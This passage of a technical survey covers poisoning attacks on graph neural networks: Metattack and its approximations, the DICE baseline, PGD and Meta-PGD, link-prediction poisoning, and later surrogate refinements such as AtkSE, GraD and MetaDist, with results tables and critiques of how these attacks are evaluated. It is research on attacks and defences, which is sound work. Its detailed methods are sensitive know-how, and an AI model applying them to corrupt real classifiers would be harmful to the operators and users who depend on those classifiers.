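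Meta-Self uses pseudo-labels. The attacker trains the surrogate once on the clean graph, records its predictions for the unlabelled nodes and treats them as the true classes for the rest of the attack. The surrogate still learns only from the real training labels, and the attacker uses the pseudo-labels only to measure how badly the trained surrogate performs. Some current attacks handle missing labels the same way, including *Attack by Unlearning* (2026), which trains a surrogate on a graph with injected nodes and uses its predictions as labels.

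Some pseudo-labels are wrong. A GCN trained on clean Cora-ML misclassifies about one node in six, and the surrogate probably does about as badly. Zügner and Günnemann also ran the attack with the true test labels, which no real attacker would have. With 5% of the edges changed, true labels gave only a slightly better average rank across networks and victims than pseudo-labels (2.0 against 2.3), and on Cora-ML the attack with true labels did less damage to the GCN. One possible reason is that a loss based on true labels also rewards changes around nodes the model already misclassifies, which gain the attacker nothing. With 10% of the edges changed, the advantage of true labels was clearer.

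Which substitute works better depends on the budget. At 5%, Meta-Self had the better average rank, 2.3 against 3.2 for Meta-Train. At 10%, Meta-Train was slightly ahead, doing more damage in five of the nine combinations of network and victim and tying in one. Later researchers have mostly treated Meta-Self as the standard version. *RGDM* (2026), which proposes a defence, calls it the most destructive variant and uses it on Cora, Citeseer and PolBlogs. That description fits the results at 5% better than those at 10%.

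### Cheaper approximations

The exact meta-gradient needs $O(N^2 + T\cdot|\theta|)$ memory to cover every pair of nodes and the weights at all $T$ steps, where $|\theta|$ is the number of weights. Computing it takes $O(T \cdot N^2)$ time for each edge the attacker changes.

One shortcut is to drop the second term of the meta-gradient. The attacker still trains the surrogate, but then differentiates the loss as if the final weights did not depend on the graph. With 5% of the edges changed, this first-order approximation raised the GCN's error rate on Cora-ML only from 16.6% to 17.2% and had no effect on Citeseer. Metattack uses the same surrogate and greedy search, so this is good evidence that its strength comes from differentiating through the training.

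The other shortcut adds up ordinary gradients with respect to the graph over the whole course of training:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dA} \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\lambda \nabla_A \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}(\tilde\theta_t, A) + (1-\lambda)\nabla_A \mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}(\tilde\theta_t, A)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$ is the loss on the pseudo-labels, $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two objectives, and the tilde means the attacker treats the weights at each step as constants. The attacker therefore needs no second derivatives and doesn't have to store the earlier weights. An edge scores highly if strengthening it would have raised the loss on average over training. Zügner and Günnemann borrowed the idea from a heuristic for a different problem and gave an intuition for it, but no derivation.

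The approximation worked well with the training loss alone ($\lambda=1$, called A-Meta-Train), raising the GCN's error rate on Citeseer from 28.5% to 31.8%. With pseudo-labels alone ($\lambda=0$, called A-Meta-Self), the error rate reached only 28.6%, so the main comparison leaves this variant out. A-Meta-Self did raise the GCN's error rate from 13.8% to 16.4% on Pubmed, a citation network with 19,717 nodes, which is about the largest graph the attack could handle on an ordinary graphics card.

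*RGDM* also uses Meta-Self on the smaller networks and A-Meta-Self on Pubmed. A defence that keeps more of its accuracy on Pubmed than on Citeseer in such a test may simply have faced a weaker attack on Pubmed.

### The random baseline

To test whether the optimisation was worthwhile, Zügner and Günnemann compared Metattack with DICE, short for "disconnect internally, connect externally". Waniek, Michalak and colleagues (2016) designed DICE in *Hiding Individuals and Communities in a Social Network* to help a group hide from community-detection algorithms. Some members cut their links with each other, and some form links with outsiders. Both steps make the group harder to find, because these algorithms typically look for groups with many internal links and few links to the rest of the network. The method needs no model and no knowledge of the whole network, and Waniek and colleagues intended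 it for people without technical training.

Researchers still use DICE as a baseline for that original purpose, for example in *Community Concealment from Graph Neural Networks* (2026). In the version for node classification, classes replace communities. For each change, the attacker randomly either deletes an edge between two nodes of the same class or adds one between two nodes of different classes. Zügner and Günnemann gave DICE the true classes of all nodes, including the test nodes, so it had more information than Metattack.

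### Results on victims the attacker never saw

The experiments used Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs, with 10% of the nodes labelled. For each of five random splits, Zügner and Günnemann computed the attack on the surrogate and then trained each victim ten times on the altered graph. The victims were again the GCN, CLN and DeepWalk. The table gives the percentage of unlabelled nodes that each victim misclassified after the attacker changed 5% of the edges.

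| Network | Victim | Clean | DICE | Meta-Train | Meta-Self | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | GCN | 16.6 | 18.0 | 22.0 | 24.5 | 21.0 |
| | CLN | 17.3 | 18.0 | 21.7 | 20.3 | 21.6 |
| | DeepWalk | 20.3 | 22.8 | 26.1 | 28.1 | 27.8 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 28.5 | 28.9 | 30.3 | 34.6 | 34.2 |
| | CLN | 28.3 | 29.1 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 32.9 |
| | DeepWalk | 34.8 | 39.1 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 36.1 |
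| PolBlogs | GCN | 6.4 | 11.2 | 16.3 | 22.5 | 25.6 |
| | CLN | 7.6 | 11.2 | 18.7 | 17.9 | 19.1 |
| | DeepWalk | 5.3 | 10.2 | 14.5 | 59.0 | 52.3 |

Meta-Self raised the GCN's error rate by about half on Cora-ML and more than tripled it on PolBlogs. Among the attacks made without the true labels, it did the most damage to the GCN on all three networks. The GCN is the victim model most similar to the surrogate. Against the other two victims, Meta-Self was the strongest attack in only two of six cases.

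DeepWalk's results vary the most. On PolBlogs, which has two classes, Meta-Self raised its error rate to 59%, which is worse than random guessing. On Citeseer the same attack had no effect, while DICE raised the error rate by more than four percentage points. Nettack raised it further, to 41.2%, after Zügner and Günnemann made the attack untargeted by choosing a random target for every change. They could run this version only on Citeseer, the sparsest of the three graphs, because it did not finish within three days on the others. Metattack does transfer to models unlike its surrogate, but an attacker can't rely on it to beat a random method on those models.

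With a budget of 1%, the attacks had little effect on the citation networks. Meta-Self raised the GCN's error rate on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 17.0%. With a budget of 10%, it raised the error rate to 34.5% on Cora-ML and 38.6% on Citeseer.

At a 5% perturbation rate on Citeseer, the GCN classified 65.4% of the nodes correctly and the column network 67.8%. Both did worse than a logistic regression that uses only the words in each paper, so the operator would have been better off discarding the links. But the links added little even before the attack, because the GCN's accuracy on the clean graph was only 71.5%, at most about four percentage points above the logistic regression.

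In Zügner and Günnemann's weight-swapping experiment on Cora-ML, described earlier, most of the harm came through the weights. A model trained on the clean graph was 85% accurate on that graph and 83% accurate on the altered one. A model trained on the altered graph was 49% accurate on that graph and 52% accurate on the clean one. Restoring the original links after training would therefore have recovered only three percentage points.

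### Which edges does the attack change?

Most of Metattack's changes are the same kinds that DICE makes. On Cora-ML, 71.4% of Meta-Self's changes added an edge between nodes of different classes, and 15.3% deleted an edge between nodes of the same class. Yet DICE, which makes only these two kinds of change and knows every node's class, did much less damage. The damage must therefore depend on which particular nodes the attacker connects.

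Zügner and Günnemann could not identify what distinguishes those nodes. The added edges tended slightly to join nodes that had few links and were far apart, but no simple measure clearly distinguished them from ordinary edges. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* (2024) later pointed out that meta-gradient attacks concentrate their changes around the labelled nodes, and attributed this to the surrogate's training loss, which covers only those nodes.

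Dropping the limit on the degree distribution made little difference to the damage on Citeseer. Allowing feature changes as well as edge changes didn't strengthen the attack either. With 10% changes, the GCN's error rate was 37.2% with both kinds and 38.6% with edges alone, a difference within the margin of error. Zügner and Günnemann suggested that a feature change counts as much towards the attacker's limit as an edge change but probably does less harm.

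### Attacks with part of the graph

The attacker in these experiments knows nothing about the victim but sees the whole graph. The attack looks weaker in the partial-knowledge test described earlier, where the attacker sees only 30% of the nodes. When each changed 10% of the edges, the attacker with partial knowledge raised the GCN's error rate on Cora-ML by 4.6 percentage points, while Meta-Self with the whole graph raised it by 17.9.

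The gap was smaller for the column network, whose error rate on Cora-ML rose by 3.5 points under the restricted attack and 5.6 under the full one. On Citeseer, the GCN again had the larger gap. Its error rate rose by 0.2 points under the restricted attack and 10.1 under the full one, compared with 3.1 and 7.0 for the column network. The extra knowledge of the graph thus helped more against the GCN, the victim that resembled the surrogate, though this comparison covers only two victims.

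### Projected gradient descent on relaxed edges

Metattack is greedy, so it never undoes a change. Suppose that changing edge $a$ alone would raise the loss by 3, changing either $b$ or $c$ alone would raise it by 2, and changing $b$ and $c$ together would raise it by 6. With a budget of two changes, Metattack picks $a$ first and can then no longer choose the best pair, $b$ and $c$.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, avoid this by adjusting all possible changes at once. They give each of the $n = N(N-1)/2$ pairs of nodes a variable $s_i$, which is 1 if the attacker flips that pair and 0 if it doesn't. They then relax the problem, which means that they let each $s_i$ take any value between 0 and 1. The attacker can now make small adjustments, as it would with an image:

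$$s^{(t)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\big[s^{(t-1)} - \eta_t \nabla f(s^{(t-1)})\big], \qquad \mathcal{S} = \Big\{s \in [0,1]^n : \sum_i s_i \le \Delta\Big\}.$$

The attack loss $f$ is low when the model's predictions are bad, and $\eta_t$ is the step size. If a step takes $s$ outside the permitted set $\mathcal{S}$, the projection $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ moves it to the nearest permitted point. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD).

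To compute the projection, the attacker first clips every value to the range from 0 to 1. If the total still exceeds the budget, the attacker instead subtracts the same number $\mu$ from every unclipped value and then clips, choosing $\mu$ so that the total equals the budget. For example, suppose the budget is one change and a step has produced the values 1.3, 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2. Clipping gives 1, 0.8, 0.4 and 0, which add up to 2.2. Subtracting $\mu = 0.55$ before clipping gives 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, which add up to 1.

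At the end, the attacker has to convert the fractional values back into whole edge changes. It treats each value as the probability of flipping that pair, draws several random sets of changes and keeps the most damaging set that fits the budget. In the example, a draw flips the first pair with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25. About 19% of draws flip both, and the attacker rejects these because they exceed the budget. Xu and colleagues made 20 draws.

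The values can rise and fall during the search, so an edge that looks useful at the start can drop out later. PGD can still miss the best set. It optimises a graph with fractional edges, and the attack may weaken when the attacker converts these into whole ones. Like Metattack, it handles every pair of nodes, which limits the size of graph it can attack.

Xu and colleagues compared PGD with a greedy search on a GCN whose weights stayed fixed, changing 5% of the edges. PGD raised the error rate from 18.2% to 28.0% on Cora and from 28.9% to 36.0% on Citeseer. The greedy search raised it to 25.2% and 34.6%, and DICE to 18.9% and 29.8%. Meta-Self raised it to only 22.7% and 31.2%, but this is weak evidence against Meta-Self because its changes are meant to take effect when the model is retrained.

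To attack a model that the operator will retrain, Xu and colleagues alternated between PGD steps on the edges and training steps on the weights. This min-max attack did about as well as Meta-Self, with error rates of 30.8% on Cora and 37.5% on Citeseer, compared with 29.6% and 39.7% for Meta-Self. They cautioned that the comparison was not quite fair, because the alternating procedure may produce poor weights that add errors of their own. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) describe the alternating method as weaker than computing an evasion attack and simply training the victim on the result.

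### Meta-PGD

Mujkanovic and colleagues combined the two ideas. Their Meta-PGD keeps the relaxed edges and the projection but replaces the ordinary gradient with the meta-gradient. With $P$ as the matrix of fractional changes, each step is

$$P^{(t)} = \Pi\Big[P^{(t-1)} + \alpha_t \nabla_P\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta(P)}(A + P^{(t-1)})\big)\Big], \qquad \theta(P) = \mathrm{train}(A + P^{(t-1)}).$$

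At each step, the attacker trains the model on the graph with the fractional changes in $P$ and differentiates the final loss through the whole training run. The attacker then moves $P$ in the direction that raises this loss and projects it back onto the budget. After the last step, the attacker draws 100 sets of whole edges and keeps the most damaging one.

The four main gradient-based attacks differ in whether they take the training into account and in whether they can revise a choice:

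| | Weights held fixed | Training unrolled |
|---|---|---|
| One edge at a time, never revised | Greedy gradient attack | Metattack |
| All edges together, revised at each step | PGD | Meta-PGD |

Mujkanovic and colleagues report that unrolling the training almost always beats transferring an evasion attack to a poisoning test, and that Meta-PGD is often stronger than Metattack. Meta-PGD needs more care because its search can stall if it starts with no changes, so they sometimes started it from a graph that another attack had already altered. Metattack has the practical advantage that one run covers every smaller budget, since its first 100 changes are the attack for a budget of 100.

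None of these methods is tied to a particular model. An attacker can compute the gradients on a surrogate GCN and transfer the result, as Zügner and Günnemann did, or compute them directly on the victim model with access to it. When a researcher tests a defence, the first approach is a gray-box test and the second is an adaptive attack, although both use the same optimiser. The adaptive attack may take more work, because some defences contain steps without useful gradients, and the researcher has to find a substitute for those steps during the search.

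Readers can't judge how hard a test was from the name of the optimiser. Mujkanovic and colleagues note that researchers testing defences often report only that they used PGD, which almost always means PGD on an undefended GCN. Meta-PGD on that GCN would be better at finding changes that harm the GCN, but those may still be the wrong changes for attacking the defence.

### Poisoning link prediction

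*Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to link prediction, where the model estimates whether an edge exists between two nodes, for example to recommend contacts in a social network. The victim is a variational graph auto-encoder (VGAE), which learns a probability distribution over vectors for each node and reconstructs the links from those vectors. The links themselves serve as training labels, so an attacker who can see the graph also has the labels. The attack therefore doesn't need to assume separate access to labels, which was the hardest assumption to justify for a fraudster.

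The attacker trains its own VGAE on the original graph. In each round of training, it calculates the attack loss on the link whose prediction it wants to change. It sums these losses over all rounds, differentiates the total with respect to the adjacency matrix, and works through the gradient's entries from largest to smallest. It adds a missing edge if the entry is positive and deletes an existing one if the entry is negative, until it has used up the budget. Metattack retrains its surrogate after each change, whereas this attack makes all its changes from a single training run.

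Li and colleagues tested their attack on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, with budgets of 1%, 2.5% and 5% of the links and 20 attempts in each case. At all three budgets, it made the victim predict a link that doesn't exist in every attempt on Cora and Citeseer and in 90% on Pubmed. Their adaptation of Metattack succeeded in 60% to 70% of attempts, and random rewiring in 15% to 20%. Making the victim miss an existing link was harder, with success rates of 40% to 50% for the new attack and 35% to 45% for the adapted Metattack. With 20 attempts, a gap of five percentage points is a single success, so these results are weak evidence that the new attack is better at hiding links.

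The success at creating false links also calls for some caution, because one per cent of the links in Cora is about 54 changes, all aimed at one prediction, whereas Nettack's budget for a node with three links is five. The published algorithm also has no rule against adding the target link itself, which would be an easy way to make a model predict it. For attacks on the whole test set, Li and colleagues describe their advantage over earlier methods as slight.

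In this setting, the attacker knows that the victim is a VGAE or another graph neural network, but does not know its layers or settings. In the experiments, the surrogate and the victim were both VGAEs. The results therefore show that the attack still works after retraining on the altered graph, but not that it would transfer to a different kind of link predictor.

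## Which choices in building the surrogate make the attack stronger?

Metattack's surrogate is a plain linear GCN. The attacker fits it to the training labels, measures its cross-entropy loss against fixed pseudo-labels, and ranks edges by a gradient computed on the current graph. Later researchers mostly kept the cycle of retraining the surrogate and changing one edge, but replaced one or more of these parts. Below, "Metattack" means the Meta-Self variant, and the budget is 5% of the edges unless stated otherwise. A "gain" is how many more percentage points of accuracy the victim loses to an attack than to Metattack.

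### An embedding that keeps the graph's distances

The last hidden layer of a graph model turns each node into a list of values, its embedding. Training on class labels pulls together the embeddings of nodes from the same class, whatever their positions in the graph. Liu and colleagues argued that this makes the surrogate's gradients specific to that model. Suppose a node lies close to class B in the graph, but the surrogate happens to embed it near class C. The gradients then point to edges that push the node towards C, and those edges may not work against a victim that embeds the node differently.

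Their method, SRLIM, makes the surrogate keep the graph's distances. It measures the distance between two nodes along the shortest path, where the length of each link depends on how similar the features of its two endpoints are, and converts the distances into similarities $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1. The same calculation on the embeddings gives similarities $h_{ij}$. The surrogate then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} + \lambda\sum_{i,j}\left[s_{ij}\log\frac{s_{ij}}{h_{ij}} + (1-s_{ij})\log\frac{1-s_{ij}}{1-h_{ij}}\right].$$

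The added term is zero for a pair whose similarity is the same in the graph and in the embedding. If the similarity is 0.8 in the graph and 0.2 in the embedding, the pair adds 0.83 to the sum.

SRLIM takes its rule for choosing edges from EpoAtk, an earlier attack that collects several candidate changes and compares the losses they produce, so comparing SRLIM with EpoAtk shows what the new surrogate contributes. With a GCN as the victim, SRLIM raised the error rate on Cora-ML to 29.4%, against 21.9% for Metattack, but EpoAtk had already reached 28.4%. Across Cora, Cora-ML and Citeseer, the new surrogate raised the error rate by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points over EpoAtk.

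The attacker in that test knew the width of the victim's layers and its activation function, so the test fell between white-box and gray-box, as Liu and colleagues concede. They also attacked ChebNet, a graph network with a different kind of filter, without giving the attacker its architecture. There, SRLIM raised the error rate by 0.9 points more than Metattack on Citeseer and 0.8 points more on Cora. On Cora-ML it did worse, raising the error rate by 1.4 points compared with 3.0 for Metattack. The tables don't include the spread across runs, so it is hard to tell whether gains this small are real.

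### Errors in the gradient

The surrogate's gradients can mislead the attacker even if the surrogate is good. In *Are Gradients on Graph Structure Reliable in Gray-box Attacks?*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) traced the errors in these gradients to several causes and built an attack, AtkSE, with a remedy for each.

One cause is that Metattack scores a whole flip by the gradient at the edge's current value. Suppose the gradient for a missing edge starts at 2 and falls steadily to −1 as the edge's value rises to 1. The full flip raises the loss by only 0.5, so another edge with a constant gradient of 1 would be a better choice. AtkSE instead averages the gradient at several points along the way:

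$$g_{uv} \approx \lambda\sum_{s=1}^{1/\lambda}\left[\nabla_A\mathcal{L}(A_{uv}=s\lambda)\right]_{uv}.$$

With $\lambda=0.2$, this means five points per edge. To reduce computation, the attacker does this only for the 64 edges with the largest ordinary gradients and doesn't retrain the surrogate at the intermediate values.

The surrogate's random starting weights also make its gradients less reliable. Liu and colleagues retrained a surrogate 500 times on the same graph and recorded the gradients of two edges. The gradients averaged about 0.004 and 0.007, but their distributions overlapped, so a single training run could rank the worse edge higher. Averaging over many surrogates would fix this but take a lot of computation. AtkSE instead adds 0.8 times the previous step's accumulated gradient to the current one. The graph changes by only one edge between steps, so the old gradients are still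 informative.

They also found that adding noise to the node features with a standard deviation of 0.001, too small to affect classification, could noticeably shift an edge's gradient. AtkSE therefore averages the gradient over five noisy copies of the features.

AtkSE's gains over Metattack on a GCN ranged from 0.9 points on Citeseer to 4.3 on PolBlogs. Against GraphSAGE, a graph network that processes a node's own values separately from its neighbours', AtkSE gained 1.6 points on Cora, 0.9 on Cora-ML and 0.1 on Citeseer, but did 1.5 points worse than Metattack on PolBlogs. In the ablations, removing the accumulated gradient weakened the attack by about 0.9 points on average over the eight combinations of dataset and victim model. Removing the sampling along the flip weakened it by 0.8 points, and removing the noisy copies by 0.5. Many of the individual differences are no larger than the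 variation between runs.

### Spending the budget on nodes that can still change

An untargeted attacker gains nothing by making a wrong prediction more wrong, but the usual loss rewards doing so, as Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023) showed in *Towards Reasonable Budget Allocation in Untargeted Graph Structure Attacks via Gradient Debias*. Let $q$ be the probability that the surrogate assigns to a node's pseudo-label. The attacker maximises $-\ln q$, whose slope has size $1/q$. A node at $q=0.1$ therefore gets a weight of 10 and one at $q=0.4$ a weight of 2.5, although the first is more thoroughly misclassified. As the attack proceeds, more nodes reach low values of $q$ and take up more of the budget.

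GraD fixes this by dropping the logarithm, so the attacker minimises the sum of $q$ over the unlabelled nodes. This removes the factor $1/q$ and adds no setting to tune. The surrogate is still Metattack's linear GCN, and the running time is about the same (200 seconds on Cora, compared with 210 for Metattack).

The gains were large for such a small change. On a GCN, they were 4.4 points on Cora, 1.2 on Cora-ML, 4.6 on Citeseer and 6.3 on PolBlogs. With a budget of 3%, they ranged from 1.6 to 5.0 points. Against GAT, which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, GraD gained 3.4 points on Cora and 12.6 on PolBlogs but only 0.2 on Citeseer. It again did worse than Metattack against GraphSAGE on PolBlogs, by 1.9 points.

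Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Efficient Partial Graph Adversarial Attack*, take the same idea further in an evasion attack. They found that most nodes in four citation networks need only a few added edges before their predictions change. Their attacker skips nodes that the model probably already misclassifies, nodes with many edges, and nodes with a wide margin between the top two classes, and uses its whole budget on the rest.

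### Training the surrogate on unlabelled nodes

GraD changes how the attacker scores the surrogate, but the surrogate still trains only on the labelled nodes. *Debiased Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Surrogate Objective* counted the resulting changes on Citeseer with 10% of the nodes labelled. On average, 177.5 of Metattack's roughly 183 changes joined a labelled node to an unlabelled one, and 0.5 joined two unlabelled nodes. GraD's changes followed almost the same pattern.

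The proposed attack, Metacon, adds a loss on the unlabelled nodes. It randomly alters the graph and trains the surrogate to give each node similar predictions in both versions while keeping different nodes' predictions apart. Metacon-D, a variant that needs less computation, compares the columns of predictions for each class instead of all pairs of nodes. Its gains on a GCN were modest, from 0.7 points on Cora-ML to 2.0 on Citeseer.

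Spreading changes across the graph does not by itself make an attack strong. PGD placed about two thirds of its changes between unlabelled nodes and did much less damage than Metattack. Computing the meta-gradient with the surrogate's weights fixed also spread the changes out, but it weakened the attack.

### Soft labels from a teacher that keeps learning

Metattack's fixed pseudo-labels are hard, meaning that each node gets a single class whether the surrogate was 51% or 99% sure of it. Peng and Xu (2026), in *Surrogate as Teacher*, replaced them with probabilities that change during the attack. Their method, MetaDist, uses two surrogates. A "teacher", initially trained on the clean graph, assigns probabilities $p_{ic}$ to each unlabelled node $i$ and class $c$. A "student", retrained on the altered graph at every step, assigns $q_{ic}$. The attacker looks for the edge that pushes the two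 furthest apart, by maximising

$$D(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac{1}{|V_U|}\sum_{i\in V_U}\sum_c q_{ic}\log\frac{q_{ic}}{p_{ic}},$$

where $V_U$ is the set of unlabelled nodes. This is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The ordinary version swaps the roles of $p$ and $q$. The reverse version needs soft labels, because it becomes infinite if the teacher gives zero probability to a class that the student considers possible.

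The choice determines which nodes the attack spends its budget on. The table shows how strongly one node influences the attack, measured by the total size of the loss gradient with respect to that node's class scores. It assumes two classes and a teacher that gives the original class a probability of 0.95.

| Student's probability for the original class | Cross-entropy | GraD | Ordinary KL | Reverse KL |
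|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.47 |
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.18 | 1.70 | 0.93 |

Cross-entropy and ordinary KL give the largest gradients to nodes that are already misclassified, while GraD and reverse KL give the largest to nodes whose classification is still undecided. Peng and Xu argue that reverse KL is better than GraD partly because its gradients are larger, by more than a factor of ten in their measurements. That can't be the whole reason, since the attacker picks the edge with the highest score, and multiplying every score by ten wouldn't change the choice. The two losses also weight nodes differently. With two classes, the reverse-KL gradient equals GraD's multiplied by the gap between the student's and the teacher's log-odds. Reverse KL therefore gives more weight to nodes the teacher classified confidently, and keeps pushing a prediction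 for a while after it has flipped. This fits Peng and Xu's observation that the nodes misclassified under GraD mostly had confidences between 0.4 and 0.7, while many of those misclassified under MetaDist had confidences close to 1.

The teacher has to change as the graph does, but not too much. A teacher fully retrained on the altered graph would match the student, which would leave no divergence to increase. One that never changed would have to judge a graph unlike the one it learned from. Peng and Xu's compromise is to move the teacher's weights $\theta_T$ by one small step after each training of the student:

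$$\theta_T^{(t)} = \theta_T^{(t-1)} - \eta_T\,\nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta_S^{(t)}}(A^{(t)})\big).$$

The attacker computes the gradient from the student's final weights $\theta_S$ but applies it to the teacher's weights. The updated teacher then makes predictions on the current graph, which the attacker uses as soft labels to choose the next edge.

In Peng and Xu's comparison of 11 attacks, MetaDist did the most damage in seven of the eight combinations of dataset and undefended victim model, and tied with AtkSE in the other, GAT on Cora-ML. It reduced a GCN's accuracy on Citeseer from 72.1% to 57.6%, while Metattack reduced it to 68.3% and GraD to 60.5%. Against GAT, MetaDist lowered accuracy more than Metattack did, by between 2.0 points on Cora and 12.6 on PolBlogs.

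The ablations suggest that the reverse KL loss contributed most to the attack's strength. Replacing it with ordinary KL, while keeping the soft labels and adapting teacher, reduced the gain over Metattack on a GCN from 8.0 to 0.3 points on Cora and from 10.8 to 1.0 on Citeseer. Removing the adapting teacher weakened the attack by between 1.1 points on Cora and 4.4 on PolBlogs. A teacher that made new predictions on the altered graph without updating its weights worked better than a static teacher on Citeseer and PolBlogs but worse on Cora. With static soft labels and reverse KL, the attack was stronger than GraD on three datasets and weaker on Citeseer, so soft labels alone may add little to what GraD achieves with hard ones.

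### Do the gains survive when others run the attacks?

Several of these attacks appear as baselines in later papers, so the original claims can be checked. The table gives the gain over Metattack on a GCN. A negative number means the newer attack was weaker.

| Attack | Tested in | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtkSE | its own paper | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| | Metacon paper | −2.6 | −4.2 | −6.1 | −2.1 |
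| | MetaDist paper | −1.9 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| GraD | its own paper | 4.4 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| | Metacon paper | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| | MetaDist paper | 5.7 | 0.7 | 7.9 | 3.2 |
| Metacon-D | its own paper | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| | MetaDist paper | −1.7 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| MetaDist | its own paper | 8.0 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 9.5 |

GraD has the best record, with a gain in 11 of 12 cases, though its advantage almost disappears in the Metacon paper. AtkSE did worse than Metattack on all four networks there. One possible cause is that AtkSE and GraD were developed on full networks, while the Metacon tests used only the largest connected part. But an appendix to the GraD paper reports gains of three to four points on the largest connected parts, so that difference can't be the whole explanation.

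Metattack's measured effect also varies between papers. It lowered a GCN's accuracy on Citeseer by 8.0 points in the Metacon paper but by only 3.8 in Peng and Xu's. Part of MetaDist's 10.8-point gain over Metattack in Peng and Xu's paper may therefore reflect a weak run of Metattack. Compared with the clean graph, MetaDist lowered accuracy on Citeseer by 14.6 points, hardly more than the 14.1 reported for GraD in its own paper.

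### How much do the training labels add?

All the attacks above use the training labels, but the Metacon tests include two that don't. BBGA, from *Black-box Gradient Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (2021), groups the nodes by spectral clustering, trains a GCN with the groups as classes, and attacks that GCN. CLGA uses a surrogate that learns embeddings by comparing altered versions of the graph.

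CLGA and BBGA did little harm on the citation networks. On Cora, CLGA lowered a GCN's accuracy by 2.4 points and BBGA by 0.9, the same as random changes, while Metattack lowered it by 6.7. On PolBlogs, BBGA lowered accuracy by 7.3 points and CLGA by 6.8, against 18.4 for Metattack. The attacks differ in more than their use of labels, so these gaps don't show how much of Metattack's strength comes from labels. PGD with a cross-entropy loss, for example, used the labels and did no damage on Cora. A cleaner test would run Metattack twice, once with the true training labels and once with clusters in their place, with everything else unchanged.

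An attacker can also do without a surrogate by exploiting what all GCNs have in common. Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, start from the link between these models and random walks. Let $M$ be the matrix of probabilities for a walker who at each step moves to a random neighbour or stays put, with equal chances. Under simplifying assumptions, the expected effect of node $i$'s features on node $j$'s scores in an $L$-layer GCN is proportional to $[M^L]_{ji}$, the chance that a walk of $L$ steps from $j$ ends at $i$. The total influence of node $i$ is then proportional to

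$$I_i = \sum_j [M^L]_{ji},$$

which anyone who has the graph can compute. Take a hub with three neighbours that have no other links. After one step, the hub's score is $\frac14 + 3\cdot\frac12 = 1.75$, and each neighbour's is $\frac14+\frac12 = 0.75$.

Attacking the nodes with the highest scores raised the loss but soon stopped causing more misclassifications, because the chosen nodes tended to influence the same other nodes. Ma and colleagues therefore choose nodes one at a time, exclude the neighbours of those already chosen, and stop counting nodes that an earlier choice strongly influences.

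The attack changed the features of 1% of the nodes, excluding the best-connected 10%, after the victim model was trained. On Citeseer, a GCN's accuracy fell from 75.1% to 65.1%, compared with 71.3% when the nodes were chosen at random. On Cora, the accuracy of a seven-layer jumping knowledge network, which combines the outputs of all its layers, fell from 86.2% to 52.7%, compared with 68.8% for random nodes.

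In practice, however, Ma and colleagues used the victim's own gradients, averaged over all nodes, to decide which features to change and in which direction. They justify this as a stand-in for an attacker's domain knowledge, but the gradients depend on the true labels and the trained model. Making the same feature changes to random nodes did a good part of the damage, so the graph-based selection explains only the remainder. The attack also can't be compared directly with Metattack, because it is an evasion attack on features. In *GAIM*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe a related feature attack as black-box, but they train a linear surrogate on the target graph to choose the nodes and features.

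### Defended victims and tuning

The papers on SRLIM, AtkSE and GraD report results only on undefended victims. Peng and Xu used Cora and PolBlogs to test all the meta-gradient attacks on three defended models: RGCN, which represents nodes by probability distributions; Pro-GNN, which learns a cleaned graph along with the model's weights; and SimP-GCN, which preserves similarity between nodes' features.

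Some of the gains carried over to the three defences. On Cora, MetaDist's lead over Metattack fell from 8.0 points on the plain GCN to 5.2 on RGCN, 3.2 on Pro-GNN and 1.6 on SimP-GCN, where the variation between runs was larger than the lead. GraD beat Metattack in all six tests, but by only 0.4 points on SimP-GCN on Cora. AtkSE and both versions of Metacon did worse than Metattack against all three defences on Cora and better on PolBlogs.

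The leads on PolBlogs look larger, but RGCN and SimP-GCN hardly protected against Metattack there. They scored 78.0% and 75.2% under it, about the same as the plain GCN's 77.6%. Pro-GNN did withstand Metattack, losing only 1.3 points, but it lost 10.0 points under MetaDist. This is the best evidence that a better attack on an undefended surrogate can also hurt a defended victim, though it comes from only one defence on one graph.

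Most of the evidence still concerns victims similar to the surrogate. Under Peng and Xu's definition of gray-box, the attacker typically knows the victim's architecture, and both their surrogate and their main victim are two-layer GCNs. The labels for such tests can also be confusing, because the GraD paper calls a GCN victim "weak transfer" and the Metacon paper calls it "strong transfer".

Tuning could weaken the gray-box claim further. Metacon's extra-loss weight and edge-dropping rate were each chosen from values between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1, which allows up to 121 combinations, while the competing attacks ran with the settings from their own papers. AtkSE's noise level was also chosen separately for each network, by performance on a validation set. If these settings were chosen using the victim's accuracy, the attacker in effect had feedback from a model it was not supposed to see.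 An attacker could avoid this by tuning on its own models and holding back some of the training labels to measure the damage. GraD is the least exposed to this objection because it adds no settings.

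## How well do perturbations made on one model work on another?

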